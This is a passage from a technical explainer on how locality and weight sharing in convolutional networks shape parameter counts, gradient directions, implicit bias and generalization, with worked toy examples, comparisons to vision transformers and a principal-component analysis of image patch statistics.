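# Locality and weight sharing in convolutional networks: effects on gradients, representations and generalization

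## Convolutional, locally connected, fully connected and attention layers

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network used mainly to analyze images. Like other neural networks, it is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer below (in the first layer, the pixel values), multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights start out random, and gradient descent trains them. It repeatedly computes how the network's error on training images would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) bases each step on one image or a small batch.

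A CNN has two restrictions, locality and weight sharing. Locality means that each unit receives input only from a small region of the image or of the previous layer. The values in that region form a patch; a patch of 3×3 pixels in three colours holds 27 numbers. Weight sharing means that every position uses the same weights, which together make up a filter. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, point out that the separate effects of the two restrictions on learning remain poorly understood, although people often credit them jointly for the success of CNNs. A network can have locality without weight sharing. A locally connected network (LCN), for example, has the connections of a CNN but separate weights at each position. In a fully connected network (FCN), every unit receives the whole input.

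### Where local, shared filters came from

Locality and weight sharing are both older than the name "convolutional network". *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a pattern-recognition network whose layout follows Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual cortex. Its feature-detecting cells are arranged in planes. All the cells in a plane have the same input connections, shifted from cell to cell, so the plane responds to one feature wherever it occurs. Cells in a further layer respond strongly whenever at least one detector in a neighbourhood does, which makes the response tolerant of small shifts. The network learned without labels. After each image, Fukushima's procedure strengthened the inputs of the most active cells and made the same change to every other cell in their planes.

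Le Cun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories kept a similar layout at the end of the 1980s but trained it with labels and gradients, as described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. They expected a fully connected network to have far too many parameters to generalize well. They used local connections because detecting and combining local features had known advantages for recognizing shapes, and they shared weights because a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others. Their network for reading zip codes had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters. After training on 9,840 digits, it misread 3.4% of 2,707 test digits.

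### Three layers, one matrix

Suppose the input is a row of $N$ pixels, $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and the layer has $N$ outputs $z_1, \dots, z_N$. The nonlinear function that follows is the same in every case, so it can wait. A fully connected layer computes

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\, x_j ,$$

with a free weight $w_{ij}$ for every pair of output and input. As *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) sets out, the other two layers need only small changes to this formula. A locally connected layer keeps it and requires $w_{ij} = 0$ whenever $|i-j| > k/2$, where $k$ is the kernel width, the number of neighbouring pixels a unit receives. A convolutional layer also requires the weight to depend only on the distance and direction from $i$ to $j$:

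$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{i-j}\, x_j .$$

Locality sets every entry of the weight matrix outside a band around the main diagonal to zero, and weight sharing makes the entries along each diagonal equal. A matrix with constant diagonals is called a Toeplitz matrix. For two-dimensional images, the matrix is made of blocks that are themselves Toeplitz matrices, and the blocks along each diagonal are identical, as *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) describes. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) stresses that convolution is still a linear operation, but with a highly restricted matrix.

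A small case makes the counting concrete. Take six pixels in a ring, so that pixel 6 is next to pixel 1, and a kernel width of 3. The fully connected matrix has 36 free weights. The locally connected matrix (left) and the convolutional matrix (right) look like this, with the band wrapping round at the corners:

```
w11 w12  0   0   0  w16         b  c  0  0  0  a
w21 w22 w23  0   0   0          a  b  c  0  0  0
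 0  w32 w33 w34  0   0          0  a  b  c  0  0
 0   0  w43 w44 w45  0          0  0  a  b  c  0
 0   0   0  w54 w55 w56         0  0  0  a  b  c
w61  0   0   0  w65 w66         c  0  0  0  a  b
```

Locality leaves 18 free weights, three for each output. Sharing reduces these to three: $a$ for the left neighbour, $b$ for the pixel itself and $c$ for the right neighbour. A layer can also share weights without locality. A filter as wide as the ring gives a weight matrix with no zeros but constant diagonals, which leaves six free weights.

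The layer types differ widely when the input is a real image. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?*, trained small CNNs on 32×32 colour images, with 3×3 filters and 10 channels in the first layer. A channel is the set of outputs that one filter produces across all positions. If the layer pads the borders to keep each channel at 32×32, the layer has 10,240 outputs. Each output depends on all 3,072 input values if the layer is fully connected, and on a patch of 27 values if its connections are local.

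| Layer | Restriction | Weights, six-pixel ring | Weights, 32×32 colour image, 10 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | none | 36 | 31,457,280 |
| Locally connected | locality | 18 | 276,480 |
| Image-wide shared filter | weight sharing | 6 | 30,720 |
| Convolutional | both | 3 | 270 |

In the image layer, locality divides the number of weights by about 114, the ratio of the size of the whole image to that of one patch. Sharing divides it by a further 1,024, the number of positions. Doubling the sides of the image multiplies the number of weights by 16 in the fully connected layer and by four in the locally connected layer, but leaves it unchanged in the convolutional layer.

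The parameter savings across a whole network can be quite different from those in a single layer. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) built a deep CNN with 1.45 million parameters, compared with 3.42 million for the locally connected version and 256 million for the fully connected one. His shallow design, with one convolutional layer below two fully connected layers, had 138 million parameters, compared with 147 million for the locally connected version and 256 million for the fully connected one. Weight sharing saves a smaller proportion of the parameters in the shallow design because most of them are in the layers above the convolution, which don't share weights.

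### Equivariance, invariance and pooling

A layer is translation equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. It is translation invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. Write $\tau$ for a shift by one pixel around the ring, $(\tau x)_i = x_{i+1}$, and write the convolution as $(Cx)_i = \sum_m w_m x_{i+m}$, where $m$ runs over the offsets in the filter. Equivariance then takes two lines:

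$$(C\,\tau x)_i = \sum_m w_m\, (\tau x)_{i+m} = \sum_m w_m\, x_{i+1+m}$$

$$\phantom{(C\,\tau x)_i} = (Cx)_{i+1} = (\tau\, Cx)_i .$$

The step from the first line to the second works only because position $i+1$ has the same weights as position $i$. In a locally connected layer, the weights would be indexed by position, and the two sides would be equal for every input only if all the filters were equal. The argument does not depend on the filter's width. Equivariance therefore comes from weight sharing alone, and the image-wide shared filter in the table is also equivariant.

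Global pooling turns equivariance into invariance. It replaces all the outputs of a channel with their sum or average, $s = \sum_i g(z_i)$, where $g$ is the nonlinear function. A shift moves the terms around the ring without changing any of them, so $s$ stays the same. For the filter $a=-1$, $b=0$, $c=1$ and an image that is 1 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere, the outputs are $(1, 0, -1, 0, 0, 0)$. If the bright pixel moves to position 3, they become $(0, 1, 0, -1, 0, 0)$. With a ReLU before the sum, the pooled value is 1 in both cases.

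Without the nonlinear function, the sum would equal $(a+b+c)$ times the total brightness of the image, so pooling would discard everything else about the image.

Mori and Weber use this construction in their model, which consists of a CNN and an LCN that both sum $g$ over all positions. The CNN is invariant for any weights, but the LCN is in general invariant only when all its filters are identical, so it has to learn the symmetry from data.

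The statement does not hold exactly for practical CNNs, because images have borders, many layers keep only every second position, and a fully connected layer at the end can treat positions differently. Le Cun and colleagues averaged over small neighbourhoods instead of summing over all positions, and then reduced the resolution. This makes the network tolerant of small shifts and distortions.

### Self-attention and the vision transformer

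Self-attention also forms each output as a weighted sum over positions, but it computes the weights from the input. Let each position $i$ hold a list of numbers $x_i$, which the literature calls a token. The layer has three trained matrices, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$, which turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W^V, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left( \frac{(x_i W^Q)(x_j W^K)^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}} \right),$$

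where $d_h$ is the length of a query, and the softmax turns the scores for each $i$ into positive numbers that add up to 1. A layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, side by side. The coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ takes the place of $w_{ij}$ in the fully connected formula, but it changes from image to image and is not itself a parameter. Because of this family resemblance, *Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021) treats self-attention as a kind of convolution with a dynamic filter.

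The vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, applies this operation to images in five steps:

1. Cut the image into square patches that do not overlap. A 224×224 colour image in 16×16 patches gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each.
2. Multiply every patch by the same trained matrix. The results are the tokens. This step amounts to a convolution with a 16×16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time.
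3. Add to each token a trained list of numbers for its position, the position embedding. The ViT also puts one extra token at the front to collect information for the final classification.
4. Apply self-attention, which mixes information between tokens, and add the result to the tokens that went in.
5. Send each token separately through a small two-layer network, identical for all tokens, and again add the result to what went in.

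The model repeats steps 4 and 5 with different weights each time, then predicts the class of the image from the extra token. The smallest of the three versions in the paper has 12 of these blocks, 12 heads per block and 86 million parameters.

A ViT keeps more of weight sharing than of locality. It applies the same patch matrix, attention matrices and per-token network to every token. Without position embeddings, shuffling the patch tokens would shuffle their outputs in the same way, which is a broader symmetry than translation equivariance. Position embeddings break this symmetry by letting the model learn to treat a patch in the corner differently from the same patch in the centre. Processing is local within the 16×16 patches and in the per-token network, but every attention layer connects all patches. According to Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the position embeddings carry no information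 about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, so the model has to learn from scratch which patches are neighbours.

Attention layers can still reproduce convolutions. Each head puts all its attention weight on one fixed offset, such as "one pixel to the left", and the output weights multiply the input at that offset by the matching filter entry. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) proves that $K^2$ heads are enough for a $K \times K$ filter on pixels, given position information that encodes offsets between tokens. On patches, nine heads are enough if the filter reaches no further than the adjacent patches. *ConViT* (2021) uses a similar construction for initialization, so its positional attention layers can start as convolutions and move away from them during training.

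### Why expressive power cannot settle the comparison

An FCN can compute any function that a CNN can, because the convolutional matrix above, with its zeros and repetitions, can serve as the weights of a fully connected layer. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (2019) uses this procedure to convert entire CNNs into FCNs that compute exactly the same function. Neyshabur points out that the functions of an FCN include those of the matching LCN, which include those of the CNN. The reverse does not hold, since an FCN can also apply a different rule at every position. Yet Li and colleagues note that CNNs do significantly better on vision tasks with the same amount of training data, so the range of functions they can compute does not explain their success.

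So the difference has to come from which of the available functions gradient descent finds during training. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Two quantities measure its effects. The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. Li and colleagues define it as the smallest number $n$ for which the error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, over the random draw of the examples and any randomness in the algorithm. Their definition applies to a learning algorithm on a class of tasks, so it requires specifying the training method as well as the architecture.

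The six-pixel ring illustrates an inductive bias. Suppose the correct rule is the filter $(-1, 0, 1)$, and we train each linear layer, with all weights starting at zero, on a single image with a bright pixel at position 2. All three layers fit that image perfectly. When the bright pixel is at position 5 instead, the convolutional layer still gives the right answer, but the fully connected and locally connected layers output zeros because gradient descent changed only the weights attached to pixel 2. The convolutional layer therefore generalizes to the new position because of weight sharing, not locality.

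Locality also helps by leaving fewer unknown weights per output. Each noise-free training image supplies one equation for each output. A fully connected output has six unknown weights, so that layer generally needs six images to determine the rule. A locally connected output has three, so that layer generally needs three images. The convolutional layer needs only one, because all six equations involve the same three weights. If the correct rule differed from position to position, the locally connected layer would still learn it from three images, but the convolutional layer could not represent it with any amount of data.

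Counting equations does not work for modern networks, which often have far more weights than their training images could determine. Neyshabur cites experiments in which the number of parameters was a very loose upper bound on the capacity of such networks. The ratio of 31 million weights to 270 is therefore not the ratio of training images needed.

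## How local, shared filters restrict the directions of the gradient

On the six-pixel ring, three layers fitted the same training image and then gave different answers for a shifted one, because gradient descent had changed different weights in each. A short calculation shows which changes are possible in general. It uses a network with one hidden layer of shared filters followed by global average pooling, the model that Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, analyze:

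$$f(x) = \beta + \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\, \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \phi\big(w_k^{T} p_j(x) - b_k\big).$$

Here $p_j(x)$ is the patch at position $j$ of image $x$, $J$ is the number of positions, and $\phi$ is the ReLU. Filter $k$ has weights $w_k$ and a threshold $b_k$, and its pooled output enters the prediction with weight $v_k$. Training minimizes the squared error $\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i r_i^2$ over $n$ images, where the residual $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ is the prediction minus the label.

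The ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 where it is negative. A small change in $w_k$ therefore affects the prediction only through patches that activate the filter, and each of these contributes in proportion to its own pixel values. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \frac{v_k}{nJ} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{J} r_i\, \mathbb{1}\big[w_k^{T} p_j(x_i) > b_k\big]\; p_j(x_i).$$

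The factors before the last one multiply to a single number, so the gradient is a weighted sum of the patches that activate the filter. Each patch's weight depends on the residual for the image it comes from.

If every position has its own filter, as in an LCN, the sum over $j$ disappears:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{k,j}} = \frac{v_k}{nJ} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, \mathbb{1}\big[w_{k,j}^{T} p_j(x_i) > b_k\big]\; p_j(x_i).$$

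The filter now learns only from patches at position $j$. For a unit in an FCN, whole images take the place of patches:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \frac{v_k}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, \mathbb{1}\big[w_k^{T} x_i > b_k\big]\; x_i.$$

With 3×3 patches from 32×32 colour images, locality limits one unit's weights to moving in 27 dimensions instead of 3,072. Weight sharing restricts the joint movement of the filters at different positions, because they must all change in the same way. It does not further restrict the directions in which a single filter can move, and may add to them, because it pools the patches from all positions.

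### The shared gradient as a projection

Both restrictions become visible at once in the full weight matrix. Let a layer compute $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$ on a ring of $N$ pixels, and let $\delta_i = \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial z_i$ be the error signal at output $i$. For one image, the gradient of the fully connected layer is the matrix $M$ with entries $M_{ij} = \delta_i x_j$. A convolutional layer has a single weight $w_m$ for all pairs $(i, i+m)$, so the chain rule adds up their gradients:

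$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_m} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i\, x_{i+m} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} M_{i,\,i+m}.$$

This is the sum of $M$ along one diagonal. Now consider the projection $\Pi(M)$, the banded matrix with equal entries along each diagonal that is closest to $M$ in squared distance. It has zeros outside the band, and each diagonal inside the band holds the mean of the corresponding entries of $M$. The mean is the sum divided by $N$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the convolutional matrix by

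$$\Delta W = -\eta\, N\, \Pi(M).$$

The LCN's step is also a projection, but it only sets the entries outside the band to zero, without the factor $N$. This factor, which comes from summing over positions, speeds up training. The comparison holds for one step from the same weight matrix. After it, the fully connected layer has generally left the set of convolutional matrices, and its later gradients differ too.

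For the ring image with its bright pixel at position 2, the error signal at zero weights is $(-1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ if the loss is half the squared error. $M$ then has only two nonzero entries, $-1$ in row 1 and $+1$ in row 3, both in column 2. Both lie inside the band, so locality removes neither. Because the rows share their weights, a gradient step raises the weight for the right neighbour by $\eta$ and lowers the weight for the left neighbour by $\eta$ in all six rows.

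Suppose the label for output 5 is also wrong, at 0.5 instead of 0. Then $M$ has another entry of $-0.5$ in row 5, column 2, and the fully connected layer starts to connect pixel 2 to output 5. Pixel 2 and output 5 are three steps apart, so locality removes this entry, and a local layer cannot fit the error.

### Two groupings of the same nine numbers

Which directions the patches span depends on how the architecture groups the inputs. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a random point $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ on a sphere in three dimensions, to which they add two zeros after every coordinate:

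$$x = (z_1, 0, 0,\; z_2, 0, 0,\; z_3, 0, 0).$$

A network with three patches of three numbers can group them in different ways.

| Grouping | Coordinates in each patch | Resulting patches | Patches span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive | 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 | $(z_1,0,0)$, $(z_2,0,0)$, $(z_3,0,0)$ | a line |
| Interleaved | 1, 4, 7; 2, 5, 8; 3, 6, 9 | $(z_1,z_2,z_3)$, $(0,0,0)$, $(0,0,0)$ | all three dimensions |

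Both ways of grouping coordinates into patches use the same inputs, patch size and number of weights. With consecutive coordinates, every patch is a multiple of $(1,0,0)$, so every update to every filter is too. With interleaved coordinates, the updates can point in any direction in three dimensions. Using separate filters at each position would not remove the restriction for consecutive coordinates, because each filter's patches would still be multiples of $(1,0,0)$. The restriction here therefore comes from locality, which determines which inputs are grouped together.

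The grouping also changes which functions the network can compute. With consecutive coordinates and pooling, the prediction has the form $h(z_1) + h(z_2) + h(z_3)$, with the same function $h$ for each coordinate. Such a network cannot compute $z_1$ alone or the product $z_1 z_2$, whereas the interleaved network can approximate any continuous function of the point. So the example shows how patches confine the gradient, but it does not separate that effect from a loss of expressive power. Liang and colleagues prove theorems about generalization based on this contrast.

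A restriction on the updates is also weaker than a restriction on the weights. Suppose a filter starts at $(0.5, -0.3, 0.2)$ and trains on patches of consecutive coordinates whose last two entries are always zero. Only the first weight changes, and the other two keep their random initial values. Those two weights don't affect the output during training, but they would add an arbitrary amount to the output for a new image with nonzero values in those positions.

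### Real patches, deeper layers and vision transformers

Patches of photographs vary in all 27 directions, but mostly in a few of them, so the restriction slows learning in the other directions without preventing it. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) solves one such case exactly, that of a single linear filter that learns to remove noise from signals. The filter's weights approach their final values separately along each eigenvector of the patch covariance. These eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the patches vary without correlation. The rate along each one is proportional to $\sigma^2 + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the patches in that direction and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, so the filter learns directions with little variance late. This law is exact only for linear filters. In the wide, nonlinear convolutional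 networks that Wang and Pehlevan trained, most directions of variation in whole images emerged at nearly the same time.

In deeper layers, the patches are blocks of features computed by earlier layers, and they often contain many more than 27 numbers. Some 3×3 filters in ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, have 512 input channels, so their patches contain 4,608 numbers. The gradient is still a sum of patches weighted by error signals, but the patches change whenever the earlier layers change, so the directions available at the end of training may differ from those at the start. Liang and colleagues prove their results for the two-layer network and offer only a schematic formula for deep ones.

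The algebra does carry over to a ViT's patch embedding, the shared matrix $E$ that turns patches into tokens. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to token $j$ of image $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \delta_{ij}\; p_j(x_i)^{T}.$$

Each row of $E$ is a shared local filter, and its gradient is again a weighted sum of patches. A 16×16 colour patch has 768 numbers, so the filter can move in many more directions than a typical CNN filter. Unlike in a typical CNN, the error signals also pass back through attention layers, so each patch's weight in the sum depends on the rest of the image.

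If smaller patches restrict the gradient in a useful way, shrinking them should help a ViT. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which Feng Wang and others trained DeiT-B, a ViT, on ImageNet photos at 128×128 pixels. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% with 16×16 patches to 81.0% with 8×8 patches and 82.3% with 4×4 patches. Smaller patches also produce more tokens, but stretching the 16×16 token sequences to the same lengths by interpolation raised accuracy to only 78.2%. These results fit the gradient explanation, but the gains could instead come from smaller patches keeping fine detail separate for the attention layers.

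### Same functions, different solutions: linear networks

An architecture can alter the gradient without altering the set of functions the network can represent. RepLKNet, a CNN with very large filters, trains each large filter alongside a small one at its centre, adds their outputs, and merges the two into an ordinary large filter after training. Apart from rescaling by normalization layers, the central weights receive updates from both filters during training, while the outer weights receive them from only the large one.

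*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem about where such differences lead in linear networks. It compares fully connected networks with convolutional ones whose filters are as wide as the input. These convolutional networks have weight sharing without locality, and their last layer is fully connected with a single output. Because neither kind of network has nonlinear functions between its layers, both compute $x \cdot \beta$ for some list of numbers $\beta$, and both can produce every $\beta$.

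The task is to separate two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$, that some $\beta$ can separate perfectly. Under the exponential loss $e^{-y\, x\cdot\beta}$, scaling up such a $\beta$ always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only the direction of $\beta$ settles. For fully connected networks of any depth, it settles on the direction of the solution to

$$\min_\beta \|\beta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n\, x_n \cdot \beta \ge 1 \;\text{ for every training example } n.$$

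This is the maximum-margin classifier, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Convolutional networks with $L$ layers minimize a different quantity under the same constraints:

$$\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L} = \Big(\sum_d |\hat\beta_d|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2}.$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the Fourier transform of $\beta$, which writes $\beta$ as a sum of waves, and $\hat\beta_d$ is the coefficient of the wave with frequency $d$. With two layers, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which favours solutions with few frequencies. The exponent $2/L$ falls to $2/3$ with three layers and $1/2$ with four, so deeper networks favour sparsity more strongly. With more than two layers, the problem is not convex, and the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which need not be the minimum.

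The penalty arises because convolution becomes multiplication in the Fourier domain. Each $\hat\beta_d$ is, up to complex conjugation, a product of $L$ coefficients, one from each layer. Gradient descent on this loss favours weights with a small sum of squares. The smallest sum of squares that gives a product of size $|\hat\beta_d|$ is $L\,|\hat\beta_d|^{2/L}$, reached when all $L$ factors are equally large. Summing this over the frequencies gives the penalty. For a fully connected network, the smallest sum of squares is $L\,\|\beta\|_2^{2/L}$, which depends only on the length of $\beta$, so depth makes no difference to the direction of $\beta$.

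The same effect appears in the gradient. With two layers and $\hat\beta_d = u_d v_d$, a small gradient step changes $\hat\beta_d$ by an amount proportional to $|u_d|^2 + |v_d|^2$, so the coefficients of frequencies with large weights grow faster.

When the only training image is the four-pixel $x = (3,1,1,1)$, with label $+1$, the fully connected network learns a $\beta$ proportional to the image itself. The image's Fourier coefficients have sizes 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the largest is at frequency zero, which represents average brightness. A two-layer convolutional network uses only that frequency, so its $\beta$ is proportional to $(1,1,1,1)$. If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the fully connected network's score falls by a third, while the convolutional network's score stays the same. The convolutional network is invariant here only because frequency zero has the largest coefficient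 in this image; a classifier built on another frequency would respond to the shift.

Gunasekar and colleagues assume that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, removed the standard convergence assumptions for a broader class of linear networks, in the limit of infinitely small steps. They also showed that, in regression with more unknowns than equations, training selects the solution that minimizes a function between a weighted sum of absolute values and a weighted sum of squares.

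Practical filters are much narrower than the image, and Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked out what this changes. They calculated the smallest sum of squared weights with which a two-layer network can produce a given $\beta$. For inputs of $D$ numbers in a single channel and filters of width $K$, the cost is

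- $2\sqrt{D}\,\|\beta\|_2$ when $K = 1$, which leads to the same classifier as a fully connected network;
- $2\,\|\hat\beta\|_1$ when $K = D$, the sparse Fourier penalty;
- between these extremes for other widths, without a simple formula even for $K = 2$.

They also proved that a filter of width $K$ can lower the cost by at most a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ compared with width 1, which is a factor of three for a filter with nine weights. So weight sharing creates the bias toward few frequencies, and locality weakens it.

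For single-channel inputs, adding filters does not change the smallest sum of squared weights needed to represent a given linear function. When Jagadeesan and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the sum of squared weights was about 10.6 with 1×1 filters, 4.9 with 3×3 filters and 3.9 with 8×8 filters. Using eight filters instead of one changed these values by less than 1%. When inputs have several channels, such as colours, a network may need several filters just to represent every linear function. Given enough filters, those of width 1 favour patterns that the channels have in common (a nuclear-norm penalty), while full-width filters favour dropping whole frequencies from all channels at once.

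### Which input directions a network responds to

Nonlinear deep networks have no comparable theorem, but it is possible to measure which directions of the input they respond to. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, used the gradient of the output with respect to the input pixels, instead of the weights. They averaged it over random initial weights and random inputs to obtain the matrix

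$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x f(x)\, \nabla_x f(x)^{T}\big].$$

If $u^T G u$ is close to zero, changing the input along the direction $u$ hardly affects the output of an untrained network. For a wide linear CNN with one hidden layer and global average pooling, it has been proved that $G$ initially changes in proportion to $GSG$, where $S$ is the covariance of the training data. Directions that hardly affect the output before training therefore continue to have little effect early in training. The geometric invariance hypothesis extends this to other architectures and to the rest of training.

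Before training, $G$ was close to a multiple of the identity matrix for a fully connected network, so all directions were roughly equal. For LeNet, a small early CNN, the large entries of $G$ lay near the diagonal and coupled nearby pixels. $G$ had a periodic pattern for both ResNet18, a deeper CNN whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output, and a vision transformer (ViT).

These differences affected what the networks could learn. In one task, the networks had to distinguish two concentric circles in a plane, with noise in all the other dimensions. A fully connected network with one hidden layer could learn this in any plane, but ResNet18 seldom generalized when the plane was random. It succeeded when both axes of the plane were strong directions of $G$ and failed when one was weak. In another test, Movahedi and colleagues relabelled the CIFAR-10 images according to a single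 direction $u$. LeNet, ResNet18 and the ViT all reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy declined as $u$ moved toward weaker directions.

Convolution alone does not produce weak directions. Movahedi and colleagues prove that $G$ remains a multiple of the identity for ReLU CNNs without pooling or skip connections. Their smallest example shows what pooling adds. A linear filter $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ moves over three inputs, and the network averages its two outputs:

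$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\theta_1 x_1 + (\theta_1 + \theta_2)\, x_2 + \theta_2 x_3\big].$$

For the input $(1, -1, 1)$ the output is zero whatever the filter, so training cannot make the network respond to this blind direction. The blind direction disappears, even with pooling, if the two positions have separate filters, as in an LCN. It also disappears with a shared filter if each position has its own output weight instead of being averaged. In both cases $G$ is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 2 and 1. The middle entry is 2 because the middle input belongs to both patches. In this example, the blind direction requires both weight sharing and pooling, and locality does not cause it.

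The evidence for the broader hypothesis comes from small image datasets and networks with at most a few million parameters, mostly without normalization layers and none locally connected. Networks can also sometimes learn along weak directions. In one experiment, ResNet18 at first struggled to fit random labels on data that varied mainly in its weak directions. With more data, and therefore more training steps, it could fit the labels, but the difficulty returned when Movahedi and colleagues enlarged the batches to keep the number of steps constant.

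## The variance spectrum of natural image patches

A shared filter's gradient is a sum of patches, so the spread of the patches affects which directions the filter learns first. This spread can be measured from a matrix in which each row holds the numbers of one patch. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Each has 900 positions for a 3×3 patch, so the patch matrix, whose rows are the patch multiset, has 45 million rows and 27 columns. An FCN trains on a matrix with 50,000 rows and 3,072 columns, and an LCN trains on 900 matrices, one per position, each with 50,000 rows and 27 columns. Locality therefore sets the number of columns, and weight sharing merges the 900 matrices into one. If photographs have similar statistics at every position, merging adds rows but hardly changes the spread of the patches.

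Principal component analysis describes that spread. Subtract the average patch $\bar p$ from each of the $M$ rows $p_r$ and compute the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{r=1}^{M} (p_r - \bar p)(p_r - \bar p)^{T}.$$

The eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of the patches' covariance matrix are the principal components, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the patches along $u_i$. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to those before it. A component's explained variance is its share of the total variance, $\lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. The variance spectrum is the list of the variances $\lambda_i$ from largest to smallest.

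### A 3×3 patch worked out

Take a grey 3×3 patch in which every pixel has variance 1 and the correlation between two pixels falls by a factor of 0.95 for each step across or down. Diagonal neighbours, for example, have a correlation of $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. Because the correlation is a horizontal factor times a vertical factor, it is enough to solve the problem for three pixels in a line:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 & 0.9025\\ 0.95 & 1 & 0.95\\ 0.9025 & 0.95 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

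The eigenvectors of $A$ are approximately $(1, 1.02, 1)$, $(-1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, -1.97, 1)$, with variances 2.869, 0.0975 and 0.034. Each of the patch's nine components combines one of these patterns in the horizontal direction with one in the vertical direction, and its variance is the product of their variances.

| Pattern | Number of components | Variance of each | Share of total, each |
|---|---|---|---|
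| Nearly constant | 1 | 8.23 | 91.4% |
| Gradient, across or down | 2 | 0.280 | 3.1% |
| Bar, a middle line against its neighbours | 2 | 0.0975 | 1.1% |
| Finer patterns | 4 | 0.001 to 0.010 | 0.1% or less |

The constant pattern accounts for most of the variance because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. With a correlation of 0.5 per step, its share would be 38%, and with uncorrelated pixels every component would have an equal share of 11%.

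The patterns are also waves of increasing frequency. The constant has frequency zero, a gradient is about half a wave across the patch, and a bar is about a full wave. So the patch spectrum is a coarse version of the image's power spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency across the whole image. Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025) recall in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* that the power spectrum of natural images follows an inverse power law, with most of the energy at low frequencies. The toy correlation also has most of its power at low frequencies. Along one axis, its power at frequency $\omega$ is $(1-r^2)/(1 - 2r\cos\omega + r^2)$ with $r = 0.95$. This is about 1,500 times larger at frequency zero than at the highest frequency the pixels can represent.

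### Patches and images from CIFAR-10

Liang and colleagues sampled 10 million 3×3 colour patches from CIFAR-10, after the usual rescaling of the colour channels. Three of the 27 directions accounted for 90% of the variance. Full images needed more than 100 of their 3,072 directions to reach the same share.

The three directions need not be the constant and the two gradients. Suppose the toy patch has three colour channels, with a correlation of 0.9 between any two of them at the same pixel. Uniform brightness then accounts for 85% of the variance, and two uniform colour contrasts account for 3.0% each, slightly more than the 2.9% for each brightness gradient. This patch also needs three directions to reach 90% of the variance, but all three are uniform across the patch and carry no spatial detail.

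Patches need 3 of 27 directions (11%) and full images need 100 of 3,072 (about 3%), so patches need fewer directions but a larger fraction of those available. The toy correlation produces the same pattern. To reach 90% of the variance, a grey 3×3 patch needs one direction of nine, and a grey 32×32 image needs roughly 30 of 1,024. A larger window contains more distinct low-frequency waves, so the count rises, but it adds redundant pixels even faster, so the fraction falls. Any smooth image would therefore show this kind of difference. It shows that a patch filter has fewer easy directions than an image-wide filter, but not that locality picks out an unusually simple part of the data.

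### Half-space depth

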